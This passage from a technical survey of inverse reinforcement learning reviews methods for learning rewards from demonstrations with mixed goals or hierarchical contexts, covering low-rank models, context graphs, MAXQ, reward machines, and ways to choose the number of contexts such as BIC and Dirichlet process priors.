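for a known weighting $\mu$ and a known function $g$. Their experiments weight all actions equally and set $g$ to zero, so each person's rewards average zero in each state, as in hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Each policy then has exactly one reward. If both of Ben's actions in cell 5 lead to equally good futures, a logit of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25 for stepping right and −0.25 for stepping left.

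This requirement is an assumption about what people want. A reward of 1 for stepping into cell 7 from cell 6 and 0 for stepping away averages one half, so it violates the requirement. The method would instead find a different reward that explains the same behaviour in the original corridor but might predict the wrong behaviour after someone moves a wall.

Under the rule, the reward is a linear function of the log policy plus a constant. The method can therefore compute a reward for each of the $k$ components and mix the results, instead of doing a separate calculation for every person. This fast version is approximate because it leaves out a correction, which differs between people, needed to turn logits into log probabilities. In 12 comparisons, the exact version did better in five and the fast version in five, with no clear difference in the other two.

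The researchers tested the fast version on simulated highway driving, a grid of four rooms, and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic. For the tests with 128 people, the table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person never visited but others did.

| Simulation | Decisions per person | Low rank | Four clusters | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
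| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.10 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The clustering method adapts the mixture method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. It matched the low-rank model on the highway task but did much worse elsewhere, probably because people who combine several tastes don't fall into a few groups. Separate rewards, each fitted to 100 highway decisions, got the direction of the preferences slightly wrong in unvisited states. The low-rank model was also up to 13 times as fast as fitting the rewards separately.

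A further experiment supports both the result and the explanation for it. The researchers deleted observations of the people who revealed most about one component in certain states, and deleted equal numbers of less informative observations elsewhere. The extra error appeared mainly in the targeted component, which suggests that accuracy depends on who visits a state as well as on the number of visits.

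The rewards also helped predict behaviour in changed conditions. When the recommender offered people's favourite topics less often, they moved into unfamiliar states. The low-rank method's performance didn't fall as people spent more time in these states, while two methods without the shared components lost about 17 percentage points for every additional tenth of the time spent there. All of these results come from simulations in which four hidden features determined everyone's reward, and nobody has yet tested the method on real behaviour.

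For people who arrive later, we can keep the components and fit only the new loadings. Learning the components from 128 people instead of 8 raised the correlation for newcomers by about 0.15. Suppose Cat has a logit of 1 in cell 3 and −1 in cell 5, and we have seen her only in cell 3. She looks the same as Ben there, so we predict that she will step right in cell 5 62% of the time, when she actually does so 27% of the time. We cannot detect this mistake from cell 3 data, however much we collect. A few observations of each newcomer in states where the components differ are more useful than many in a state where we have already seen them. If the fit is poor in those states, it is reasonable to add a component, since in the experiments too many components did little harm, while too few made the results gradually worse.

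### Learning a new task from a few demonstrations

A robot that has watched many tasks may get only a few demonstrations of the next one, with the objects in different places each time. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) assume that the robot can practise the new task but has only recordings of the old ones. This rules out PEMIRL's usual training, which requires running the policy in the environments of all the tasks.

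Their method splits the reward into two parts:

$$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The first part, $d$, is a discriminator that compares a demonstration with a single state and action and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would take that action in that state. It trains on all the tasks, using pairs from the same task as positive examples, and pairs from different tasks and the robot's own attempts as negative ones. What it learns about matching behaviour to a task can then carry over to a task with few demonstrations.

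A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has dropped the block and is far from expert behaviour. The second part, $p$, estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that an expert would visit. Training sets $p$ to zero at expert states and pushes it up everywhere else, but discourages it from rising by more than a small amount $\zeta$ per step, so the length of the shortest route back limits the estimate. With the published settings, $\lambda=100$ and $\zeta=0.001$, each step towards expert behaviour adds about 0.1 to the reward. Going in a circle adds nothing from this part, because the gains and losses cancel.

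Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, block stacking and seven tasks for a robot arm, with between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The table gives the average success of the nine alternatives, with one row for the best of the four imitation methods and one for each of the other five:

| Kind of method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrators, conditioned on a demonstration (best of the four imitation methods) | 40.7% |
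| GAIL | 35.9% |
| Adversarial IRL trained on all tasks | 26.1% |
| Distance to the goal, learned from the demonstrations | 19.0% |
| Multi-task discriminator trained in advance | 14.6% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |

The new method did best on eight of the nine tasks, and it beat the best alternative for each task by an average of 24.7 percentage points. Some of the individual leads are uncertain. When locking a door, for example, it scored 57.6% with a margin of error of 32 points, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative.

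PEMIRL's low score reflects how much training it needs more than the quality of its rewards. It had to divide a fixed training budget among all the tasks, and it was the only method that didn't start from a policy copied from the demonstrations. The score is still a reason for caution for anyone who needs only one new task and lacks the resources to train on the rest.

Both parts of the reward contributed. Without the recordings of other tasks, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the distance part alone, which suggests that the discriminator is useful mainly because it shares what it learns across tasks. In block stacking, success improved when the number of other tasks rose from two to four and then levelled off.

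The other tasks must come from the same robot and the same kind of environment. If the new task looks similar but requires the opposite movement, the discriminator may accept the wrong behaviour. The method then makes the error worse, because it treats any state accepted with high confidence as an expert state, and the distance part starts to guide the robot towards it. The experiments didn't include such a task.

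The reward also changes with the robot's policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang say it can't train a new policy from scratch. The 81.2% therefore measures how well sharing helps a robot learn a task. PEMIRL's frozen rewards in the altered maze are better evidence that sharing can recover what the demonstrator wanted.

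## Building prior knowledge of the hierarchy into the reward

Most of the methods so far infer contexts and rewards together from the demonstrations alone. Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this leaves out knowledge people already have. For example, anyone who records a drive knows whether the country drives on the left and that a taxi has to collect a passenger before delivering them. They criticize PEMIRL for ignoring dependencies between contexts, HIRL for having no hierarchy among its subtasks, and option-based IRL for having only one level. Their method, Context-Hierarchy IRL, takes the structure from the analyst and learns only the rewards.

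The complaint is reasonable, but Context-Hierarchy IRL also changes the problem by requiring a context label for every step, which PEMIRL and the original HIRL do not need. It therefore skips the hardest part of learning from pooled goals and addresses only how to share data among contexts the analyst can already name.

### One network module for each context variable

Each demonstrated step is a triple $(\kappa_t,s_t,a_t)$, where $\kappa_t$ is the context label. The method cuts a demonstration wherever the label changes, so every piece has a single context.

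The analyst also supplies a context graph. Its nodes are context variables, and its arrows, which never form a loop, show how the variables depend on one another. A path from the root to a leaf assigns one value to each variable it passes, and together these values specify a full context. In the driving example, the path passes through the traffic rule (keep left or keep right) and then the driver's intention (go straight, turn left or turn right).

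Each variable gets a module, a small neural network with a separate set of parameters for each value of the variable. To build the reward for a context, the method joins the modules along the path, so that each one's output is the next one's input. For a left turn in a country that drives on the right, this gives

$$R_\kappa(s)=g_{\text{out}}\Big(g_{\text{intention}}\big(g_{\text{rule}}(g_{\text{in}}(\phi(s));\,\theta_{\text{keep right}});\,\theta_{\text{turn left}}\big)\Big)$$

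where $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are modules at the root and the leaf that don't belong to any variable. Two traffic rules and three intentions make six rewards, but they need only five sets of context parameters.

The main benefit of the shared network is that each set of parameters learns from more data. Having one fewer set hardly matters. If 60 demonstrations are spread evenly over the six contexts, a separate reward for each context would learn from ten. In the shared network, the parameters for each traffic rule learn from 30 demonstrations, and those for each intention learn from 20.

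The savings grow quickly with more variables. Gao and colleagues describe a graph whose four variables have 20, 30, 10 and 20 values, which makes up to 120,000 contexts. They say their method needs 1,250 parameter sets, but the formula they print gives 1,230. Their stated rule of one set per value, which gives five sets in the driving example, would give only 80 here. All three counts are far below 120,000.

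To fit the rewards, the method maximises the probability of all the demonstrations, with penalties that keep the parameters small. Leaving the penalties aside, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_\kappa(s)}=\hat\mu_{R_\kappa}(s)-\hat\mu_{D_\kappa}(s)$$

The first term is the number of visits to state $s$ in context $\kappa$ predicted under the current reward, and the second is the number the demonstrators made. Suppose the model predicts three visits to a square on the wrong side of the road and the demonstrators made none. The gradient is then +3, so the next update lowers the reward for that square. Multiplying by $\partial R_\kappa/\partial\theta$ passes this correction back through the modules on the path. For a left turn in right-hand traffic, the update changes only the "keep right" and "turn left" parameters, not the other three sets.

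The network can also produce a reward for a combination that nobody demonstrated. If the recordings include no right turns in left-hand traffic, it can combine the "keep left" and "turn right" parameters, which were trained on other trips. But the recorded right turns would all come from right-hand traffic, where a right turn doesn't cross the oncoming lane, so the "turn right" parameters would not reflect the need to wait for a gap. Sharing parameters is safe only if the first module describes the road in terms that mean the same thing under both rules, such as "this turn crosses oncoming traffic".

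### The taxi and the MAXQ task graph

When the contexts are subtasks, Gao and colleagues take the structure from MAXQ, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates the method with a taxi that must pick up a passenger at one of four terminals on a 5-by-5 grid and drop them at another. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place.

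A MAXQ subtask has a stopping condition, a list of permitted actions, which can include other subtasks, and a pseudo-reward that rates the states in which it might stop. A task graph shows which subtasks each subtask may call, and no subtask may call itself, even indirectly. In the taxi task, "get the passenger" and "put the passenger down" both call "navigate to a terminal", so the agent only has to learn navigation once.

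Each subtask also depends on only part of the situation. For example, the passenger's destination doesn't matter while the taxi is on its way to the passenger.

| Task | What it has to track | States |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Taxi's square, passenger's location, destination | 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 |
| Get | Taxi's square, passenger's location | 25 × 5 = 125 |
| Put | Taxi's square, destination | 25 × 4 = 100 |
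| Navigate to a given terminal | Taxi's square | 25 |

The passenger has five possible locations because they may be in the taxi.

Dividing a task into subtasks doesn't help much unless each subtask tracks only the variables relevant to it. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich counts the values that a learner has to store. Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000, one for each of six actions in 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask tracks everything, but only 632 if each subtask leaves out irrelevant variables. In his experiments, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning when subtasks tracked everything and much faster when they didn't.

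He also gives conditions under which we can safely ignore a variable, mainly that it must not affect how the relevant variables change or how much each available action is worth. In ordinary reinforcement learning we can check this because we know the reward. In IRL we don't, so leaving out the destination means assuming that the demonstrator ignores it too. If a driver approaches the passenger from whichever side suits the coming trip, the same reduced state leads to different actions for different destinations. The fit then averages over the destinations, which again pools different goals, this time within a single subtask.

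Another assumption is that the demonstrator looks no further ahead than the current subtask. MAXQ learns a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask is solved as well as possible in isolation, given how the subtasks below it behave. Suppose someone is leaving a room with two doors. The near door is two steps away and the far door four, but their destination is ten steps beyond the near door and three beyond the far one. A sensible person takes the far door, because the whole trip is then seven steps rather than 12. A learner that fits a separate reward to "leave the room" would assign a higher reward to the far door, and an agent trained on that reward would keep using the far door even in a building where the near door gives the shorter route. The taxi task avoids this problem because each of its subtasks can end in only one place.

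### How well the graph worked

Gao and colleagues compared their method with plain maximum-entropy IRL, a single neural network for all contexts, and a modified HIRL that learns a nearly independent reward for each context and doesn't search for subgoals. Every method received the same context labels, so the comparison tests how best to use the labels, not whether any method could find hidden contexts.

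In the simplest test, a robot had to reach one of four places, so there was only one context variable. Context-Hierarchy IRL and the modified HIRL did about equally well, as expected, since they have almost the same structure with one variable. Context-Hierarchy IRL had a small advantage at a simulated road junction with two variables. Its advantage was clearer in the taxi task, which had ten contexts, in both reward accuracy and training time.

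Letting each subtask ignore irrelevant variables made training faster, but it didn't noticeably improve the final reward. With at least 64 demonstrations, Context-Hierarchy IRL learned good rewards with or without this change. The speedup mattered more on a 20 by 20 grid than on a 5 by 5 grid.

The largest test used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The methods learned from overhead images of the road around the car. This test had no predefined true reward, so the researchers measured the distance between the path each method produced and the path the demonstrator took.

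| Method | Path error, full routes | Path error, intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.713 m | 2.248 m |
| Modified HIRL | 0.542 m | 0.434 m |
| Context-Hierarchy IRL | 0.440 m | 0.234 m |

Intersections matter most because the driver's intention changes the route there. Giving each context its own reward cut the error at intersections by 1.81 m, and sharing modules through the graph cut it by another 0.20 m. About 90% of the improvement therefore came from separating the contexts, which doesn't require a graph. The graph's share was larger on full routes, at 37%. Anyone with labelled contexts and plenty of data could get most of the benefit at intersections from the simpler method of separate rewards.

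### If the graph is wrong

Gao and colleagues gave their method only graphs that suited the tasks, so their results don't show how much harm a mistake in the graph would do. In the taxi graph, "get" and "put" share one navigation module. This assumes that a driver moves around in the same way with a passenger as without one, which could easily be false.

Suppose a taxi driver can take a fast, bumpy road or a slow, smooth one. They choose the fast road 90% of the time when the taxi is empty, but only 10% of the time with a passenger. If the recordings contain equal numbers of both kinds of trip, a module shared between them fits a reward that predicts the fast road 50% of the time for each. More recordings would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. An agent trained on this reward would have no preference for the smooth road when carrying a passenger.

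Dietterich warns that a badly chosen hierarchy leads to a worse policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the damage is visible because the agent gets less reward. In IRL, the mistake becomes part of the fitted reward, so the agent may do very well by a reward that nobody holds. The remedy is to check the fit separately for each context. In this example, the predictions would be off by 40 percentage points in both contexts, even though the average over all trips would look perfect.

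### Letting the demonstrations decide which rule applies

The analyst doesn't have to supply a full graph. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is about social norms, such as a robot keeping out of an occupied bathroom. The recordings include the circumstances that might matter, but not which norm applied at each step.

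Their method learns a reward $R_k$ for each norm, plus $R_0$ for the robot's ordinary task. It also learns a network that looks at the state $s_t$ and the circumstances $c_t$ and gives each reward a weight. The weights add up to one, and the reward at that moment is

$$R_t(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k(s_t,c_t)\,R_k(s)$$

The demonstrations train the weights as well as the rewards. If the demonstrator's action is better than average according to one norm's reward, the method raises that norm's weight in those circumstances. For example, a waiter who turns towards a guest with an empty glass provides evidence that "serve this guest" is active.

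Keeping the circumstances out of the state greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. One experiment takes place at a party on a 15-by-15 grid. Five guests each either want something or don't, which gives 32 combinations of needs and 7,200 combined states. The researchers estimate that the computation grows with the square of the number of states, so including the guests' needs would multiply it by 1,024. Planning separately for six rewards takes only six times as much computation as planning for one.

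The method learned to serve the guests who needed something and avoid the rest about as well as the simulated expert that supplied its demonstrations. With five guests, Bayesian IRL, an earlier method that weighs many possible rewards by probability, also succeeded. The new method did better in a second scenario, where a supply car had to help a marathon runner at some of five stopping points and keep away from the others. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of guests or stopping points, while that of the three older methods grew exponentially. Bayesian IRL was still faster at the sizes tested, so the new method's speed advantage over it is only a prediction for larger problems.

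The saving depends on assuming that the agent's actions don't affect the circumstances. This is reasonable for the weather but doubtful for a party, where a guest who has just received a drink stops wanting one. The planner also doesn't anticipate changes in the circumstances, so it can't represent a waiter who stands near a guest whose glass is almost empty.

### Reward machines

In some tasks, the reward depends on what has already happened. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks this history. It has a few nodes, and each state of the world carries a label, such as "at the key" or "at the door". From the current node, the label determines the next node and the reward. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) shows that an agent can learn such a machine from experience and use it to solve tasks in which it can't observe everything. But that agent receives rewards as it acts, which an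 observer in IRL does not.

HIRL's progress bits amount to a reward machine whose nodes form a single chain. A general reward machine can branch, so it can handle the ten people who each had an errand at both ends of the corridor. It needs four nodes, for "nothing done", "left errand done", "right errand done" and "both done". People can reach the last node by either route, so the machine doesn't have to specify one order for the errands.

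In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the reward machine from behaviour alone. For each candidate machine, they add its current node to the state, compute the $Q$ values, and calculate the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under a Boltzmann policy. They combine this likelihood with a prior that favours simple machines. Under the prior, each entry in the machine's table has a 3/4 probability of giving zero reward and a 3/5 probability of staying at the same node.

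With three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards, there are $6^9$, or about ten million, candidate machines, which is far too many to check. The search therefore uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random machine, proposes random changes, and accepts those that improve the result, along with some that don't. The acceptance rule becomes stricter over time.

Topper and colleagues' search gives the prior much more influence than Bayes' rule would. To keep the search moving, they divide the log-likelihood by a "temperature" that never falls below a fixed minimum, but they don't divide the log prior. In their first test, the minimum is 200. Changing one entry from "stay" to a particular other node divides a three-node machine's prior probability by three. Under Bayes' rule, the log-likelihood would have to rise by $\log 3\approx1.1$ to offset this. At a temperature of 200, it has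 to rise by 220. That test had 25,000 demonstrated steps, so an improvement of 0.009 per step would be enough. With only a few demonstrations, the prior's preference for simplicity would almost always outweigh the data.

In all three grid worlds, an agent trained on the inferred machine earned at least as much true reward as the demonstrator. In one of them, where two coffee machines made drinks of different value, the agent earned 2.0 and the demonstrator 1.37, because the agent avoided the demonstrator's mistakes. The inferred machines were therefore good enough to act on, though a different machine could have led to the same behaviour. The analyst also had to supply the labels, the number of nodes and the possible values of the reward.

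### What behaviour reveals about the machine

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses logic instead of a prior. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the corridor with the key and the door, people in cell 4 go left if they haven't been to the key and right if they have, so one node can't be enough. The method collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. It then finds the rewards by ordinary IRL.

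Histories of length $|S|u_{\max}^2$ are provably always long enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes the machine might have. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, this comes to $16\times4^2=256$ steps. In practice, six steps were enough to recover the correct machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

The method can recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, but this machine may leave out something important. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a third. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 forever afterwards. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected the reward, so it moved at random and its behaviour looked the same in both cases. When up to four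 nodes were allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. With a limit of three, the solver found only one, which was smaller than the true machine. Preferring a simpler machine had removed a distinction that the designers cared about.

Both methods also assume that everyone is doing the same task. Suppose half the people in the corridor always want the left end and half the right, and they start in different cells. Most of those who walk from cell 2 to cell 4 want the right end and will keep going right, while most who arrive from cell 6 will keep going left. Because people act differently in cell 4 depending on where they came from, the solver would add a node to remember this. No one's goal depends on it, and the apparent memory comes from pooling people with different goals. Inferring a reward machine therefore requires first sorting the demonstrations by goal.

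### Asking for the missing histories

Labels are also prior knowledge, and a wrong label can hide an event that matters. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need for them. The solver must find the labels and the reward machine together, using only the sequence of states and the demonstrator's policy. The same bound on history length holds.

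The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the method selects which ones to query. It samples machines that still fit and looks for pairs of histories that some of them assign to the same node and others to different nodes, ideally in an even split. It then queries how the demonstrator would act after each history. If the answers differ, every machine that assigned both histories to the same node is wrong, which can eliminate half the candidates at once. If the answers are the same, the query rules out no machines, because two different nodes can lead to the same behaviour.

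In the first test, a warehouse robot had to collect items, drop them off and avoid a danger zone. The search started with more than 150,000 candidates, and the researchers kept 10,000. It found the correct machine and labels in all 15 trials, using histories of up to 12 steps. Asking about random histories had made no useful progress by 20 steps. In the patrol task, the search succeeded in about 97% of trials. It also needed 0.15 gigabytes to store the pairs of histories, while the exhaustive method needed 25.

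These are strong results for a method that starts without labels, but it needs access to the demonstrator's exact probability of each action after any possible history. Real recordings give only frequencies, and two frequencies nearly always differ slightly, so applying the rule literally would put almost every history at its own node. Shehab and colleagues say their earlier method, which uses known labels, has an extension that allows for such errors, and they suggest adapting it. They describe the new work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool.

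### Writing the structure down in words

People can often explain a rule more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn written instructions into two reward functions. The high-level reward, $r_H(o^-,s,o)$, scores the choice of option $o$ in state $s$ after the previous option $o^-$. The low-level reward, $r_L(s,o,a)$, scores each action $a$ taken while option $o$ is running.

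The two levels can express instructions that a reward based only on states and actions cannot. For example, "Pick up a different kind of object from last time" depends on the previous option, and "Keep away from the stool when you are fetching an egg" depends on the current one. We could add this information to the state, as HIRL does with progress bits, but we would then have to decide in advance what to record.

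The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to generate 24 sets of rewards for each setting, and trained agents on those that ran without errors. The table shows how often an agent achieved the best possible score for both the task and the instructions, counting only rewards that still let the agent finish the task.

| Simulation | Single-level reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
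| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The salad result is the most interesting because a single-level reward could have expressed that instruction. That required checking the positions of individual ingredients, and only one of the generated rewards did so correctly. People who watched videos of the agents agreed with the scores. They rated how well the agents followed the chopping order at 4.47 out of 5 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with single-level rewards. A newer model would probably make fewer coding mistakes, but it still couldn't make a single-level reward depend on an option the reward can't access.

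None of this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because the researchers used no demonstrations and supplied the options, the reward for completing the task and the instructions. The resulting reward fits what someone wrote, and people don't always behave as they describe. For IRL, such a reward is more useful as a proposed structure that demonstrations can support or contradict.

### Fixed, adjustable or learned

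An analyst can treat the structure as fixed, as Gao and colleagues do, start with a prior belief about it and update that belief with the data, or try to learn it from the data alone.

A fixed structure makes sense for facts about the world. A taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, and the law settles which side of the road to use. It is riskier for claims about what people want, such as the claim that a driver has the same preferences with and without a passenger. For these, a simple compromise is the form that Chen, Paleja and colleagues used for playing styles, a shared reward plus a penalised correction for each context:

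$$R_\kappa(s,a)=R_{\text{shared}}(s,a)+\delta_\kappa(s,a),\qquad\text{with penalty }\frac{\lVert\delta_\kappa\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A very small $\sigma$ forces every context to use the shared reward, and a very large $\sigma$ gives each context a separate reward. For the driver with the bumpy road, let $\delta$ be the difference in value between the two roads and set $\sigma=1$. After ten choices in each context, nine of them as expected, the model predicts that the empty taxi takes the fast road 78% of the time. After 100 choices in the same proportion, it predicts 88%, close to the true 90%, while the fixed graph still predicts 50%.

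Data can correct a belief only if they include situations where the belief affects the predicted behaviour. Suppose we start out 99% sure that the driver's preferences are the same in both contexts, and the alternative is the 90% and 10% described above. Recorded choices from both kinds of trip favour the alternative by about 0.37 each in log-likelihood on average, so around 13 choices are enough to make it more probable. But if every recording shows a taxi with a passenger, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, and we will still be 99% sure however many trips we record.

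Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study environments whose responses depend on history through a finite automaton. They prove that if two candidate automata make the same predictions for every history the recorded policy can produce, the odds between them stay at their prior value. This can happen even if the policy visits every state of the true automaton. In their example, one model stores a cue and the other doesn't, but their predictions differ only after the action "run", so data from an agent that always waits can't distinguish them.

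The algorithm runs both automata, looks for a reachable pair of states where their predictions differ, and returns the action that would separate them. Choosing experiments one step at a time can miss this action, because no first action was informative by itself in any of the four test problems. In another test, the informative action was at the far end of a corridor eight rooms deep. Five planned runs shifted the odds by a factor of about 1,000, while five random runs typically shifted them by a factor of 1.15. The theorem and the algorithm concern environments, not rewards, but an analyst could use the same idea to compare two context graphs. In the taxi example, that would mean recording some trips without a passenger.

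Learning the structure from scratch avoids starting with a wrong assumption, but most current methods still need a lot of help. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) divides earlier work on learning multi-level hierarchies into methods that rely on heavily annotated plans and methods that need weaker labels. Even OMPN, one of the latter, needs labelled actions, a fixed number of levels, and the order of the skills when it is used. Dietterich hoped that task graphs would develop as belief networks did. Experts first drew belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, by hand, and algorithms later learned them from data.

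A fair comparison of the three approaches would use simulated taxi drivers whose true rewards the researchers know. Half of the simulations would use drivers who navigate the same way with and without a passenger, and half would use drivers who don't. Every method would start from the same graph, with a shared navigation module, so the graph would be right in the first half and wrong in the second. The researchers would test the fixed graph, the version with corrections, a method that learns the graph, and separate rewards for each context. They would vary the number of demonstrations and repeat the tests with some labels wrong and with no labels. They would also leave at least one combination of contexts out of training and measure EVD separately for each context, both before and after moving a wall.

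When the fixed graph is right, it should be more accurate than the version with corrections if there are few demonstrations. When it is wrong, its error should stop falling even as demonstrations are added. It would be useful to measure how many demonstrations the version with corrections needs to overtake the wrong graph, and how much accuracy it loses when the graph is right. If it loses very little, there is little reason to fix assumptions about people's preferences in advance, except to save computing time.

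## Choosing the number of contexts and testing the rewards

Many of the methods so far leave the analyst to choose $K$, the number of contexts. If $K$ is too small, at least one context merges different goals. If it is too large, people who share a goal end up in separate contexts, leaving less data to fit each reward. Analysts can't choose $K$ by the fit to the training data, because adding a context never lowers the best possible likelihood. They can instead use a score that penalises extra contexts, use a prior that allows new contexts to appear, or cluster the behaviour before fitting any reward. None of these methods shows that the rewards are right, so analysts need to test the rewards separately.

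### A penalised score

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs the fit against the number of parameters:

$$\text{BIC}=p\log n-2\log\hat L$$

Here $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, $p$ is the number of free parameters, and $n$ is the number of independent observations. The analyst fits the model for several values of $K$ and picks the value with the lowest BIC.

Of the ten corridor walks with mistakes, eight are straight and two are mixed. Each context has one weight, and $K$ contexts have $K-1$ free shares because the shares add up to one.

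| Contexts | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −20.8 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 3 | −14.1 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 5 | −14.1 | 39.8 |

Adding a second context improves the fit by far more than BIC's penalty for the extra parameters, and adding a third doesn't improve it at all, so two contexts give the best BIC. The alternative account of these walks, in which some people wander at random, fits equally well but needs three contexts. Its BIC is worse only because it has more parameters, which isn't evidence that nobody wandered.

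If each demonstrator keeps one goal, the demonstrations are the independent observations, so $n$ should be the number of demonstrations, though it is easy to use the number of steps by mistake. With 100 demonstrations of 50 steps and 20 weights per reward, another context adds 21 parameters. It has to raise the log-likelihood by 48 if $n$ is the number of demonstrations and by 89 if $n$ is the number of steps.

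BIC's penalty comes from an approximation that assumes the data determine every parameter. A spare context with a share of zero breaks this assumption because it can have any reward, and BIC then tends to penalise the extra context too heavily. BIC is even less useful for neural-network rewards, where the number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. Held-out log-likelihood avoids counting parameters, but it has to be a true forecast, and PRISM's steadily rising scores probably were not.

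### A prior that allows new contexts

Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process prior, as HIRL does for subtasks, to avoid fixing the number of goals. Their algorithm goes through the demonstrations one at a time and reconsiders each one's context $c_i$, given where all the others currently are:

$$P(c_i=k\mid\text{rest})\propto\begin{cases}n_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_k(a\mid s) & \text{for an existing context }k\\[1mm] \alpha\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) & \text{for a new context}\end{cases}$$

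Here $n_k$ is the number of other demonstrations in context $k$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy for a reward drawn at random from the prior. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily new contexts appear.

Suppose nine people in the corridor share a context in which they step right with probability 0.9, and a tenth takes three steps left. With $\alpha=1$, the existing context scores $9\times0.001=0.009$. A new context with a random reward scores 0.125 if that reward makes left and right equally likely, so the tenth person joins it with probability 93%. If the random reward favours the right end as strongly as the existing one does, that probability is 10%. The algorithm therefore has to try many random rewards, and when rewards have many features, few of them will fit anyone.

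Between rounds of sorting, Choi and Kim's algorithm takes a small gradient ascent step on each reward, with some random noise, instead of solving a full IRL problem. The algorithm converged much faster than EM in their grid world. They also tested it on a simulated highway with three drivers and three demonstrations from each.

| Method | Contexts found | Average EVD |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each demonstration | – | 0.52 |
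| EM, at most three contexts | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most six contexts | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process | 3.1 | 0.36 |

EM did worst when the researchers gave it the true number of contexts, because it often merged two drivers and couldn't separate them again. Extra contexts helped it separate them. The low error of the separate rewards suggests that splitting people too finely does less harm than merging them, at least when each demonstration is informative.

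Four people with different styles each played the video game *Mario Bros.* three times. The algorithm found five contexts. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's games and split the enemy killer's games between two contexts. The rewards for those two contexts both favoured killing enemies and penalised collecting coins, but one penalised coins less. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's game as an error.

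Bighashdel and colleagues combine the same assignment rule with neural networks. A shared network turns the features of each state into a more useful set, and each context has its own small linear reward over those new features. The algorithm draws a context for each demonstration from the probabilities above, updates the networks, and removes empty contexts. In grid worlds with one to six true rewards, it was less sensitive to the number of true rewards than versions with $K$ fixed at two or five, including when the researchers reused the learned rewards in new random worlds.

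The analyst still has to choose $\alpha$. With three true rewards, Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results from values between 0.5 and 1. Lower values gave too few contexts and higher values too many, and both raised the error. Under the prior, the expected number of contexts also grows with the data, even if the number of goals doesn't. With $\alpha=1$, it is about 5.2 for 100 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000.

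It is also easy to stop the algorithm too early. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pooled 20 demonstrations of two goals on a small grid. They scored the sorting with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random sorting. With $\alpha=5$, one run had three contexts and a score of 0.46 after 300 rounds, while their main run reached two contexts and a perfect score after 500.

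Finding the right number of contexts is weak evidence that the demonstrations were sorted correctly. Adding a third goal lowered the score to between 0.48 and 0.58. The paper reports the right number of contexts in every run, though it also describes a run that kept merging two of the three. The default grid contained no blue objects, so demonstrators who liked blue could only avoid red, and their routes overlapped with those of demonstrators who liked black.

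### Sorting behaviour before learning rewards

Mone and colleagues sort behaviour first with a method called Contrastive Multi-Intention IRL, which has three steps.

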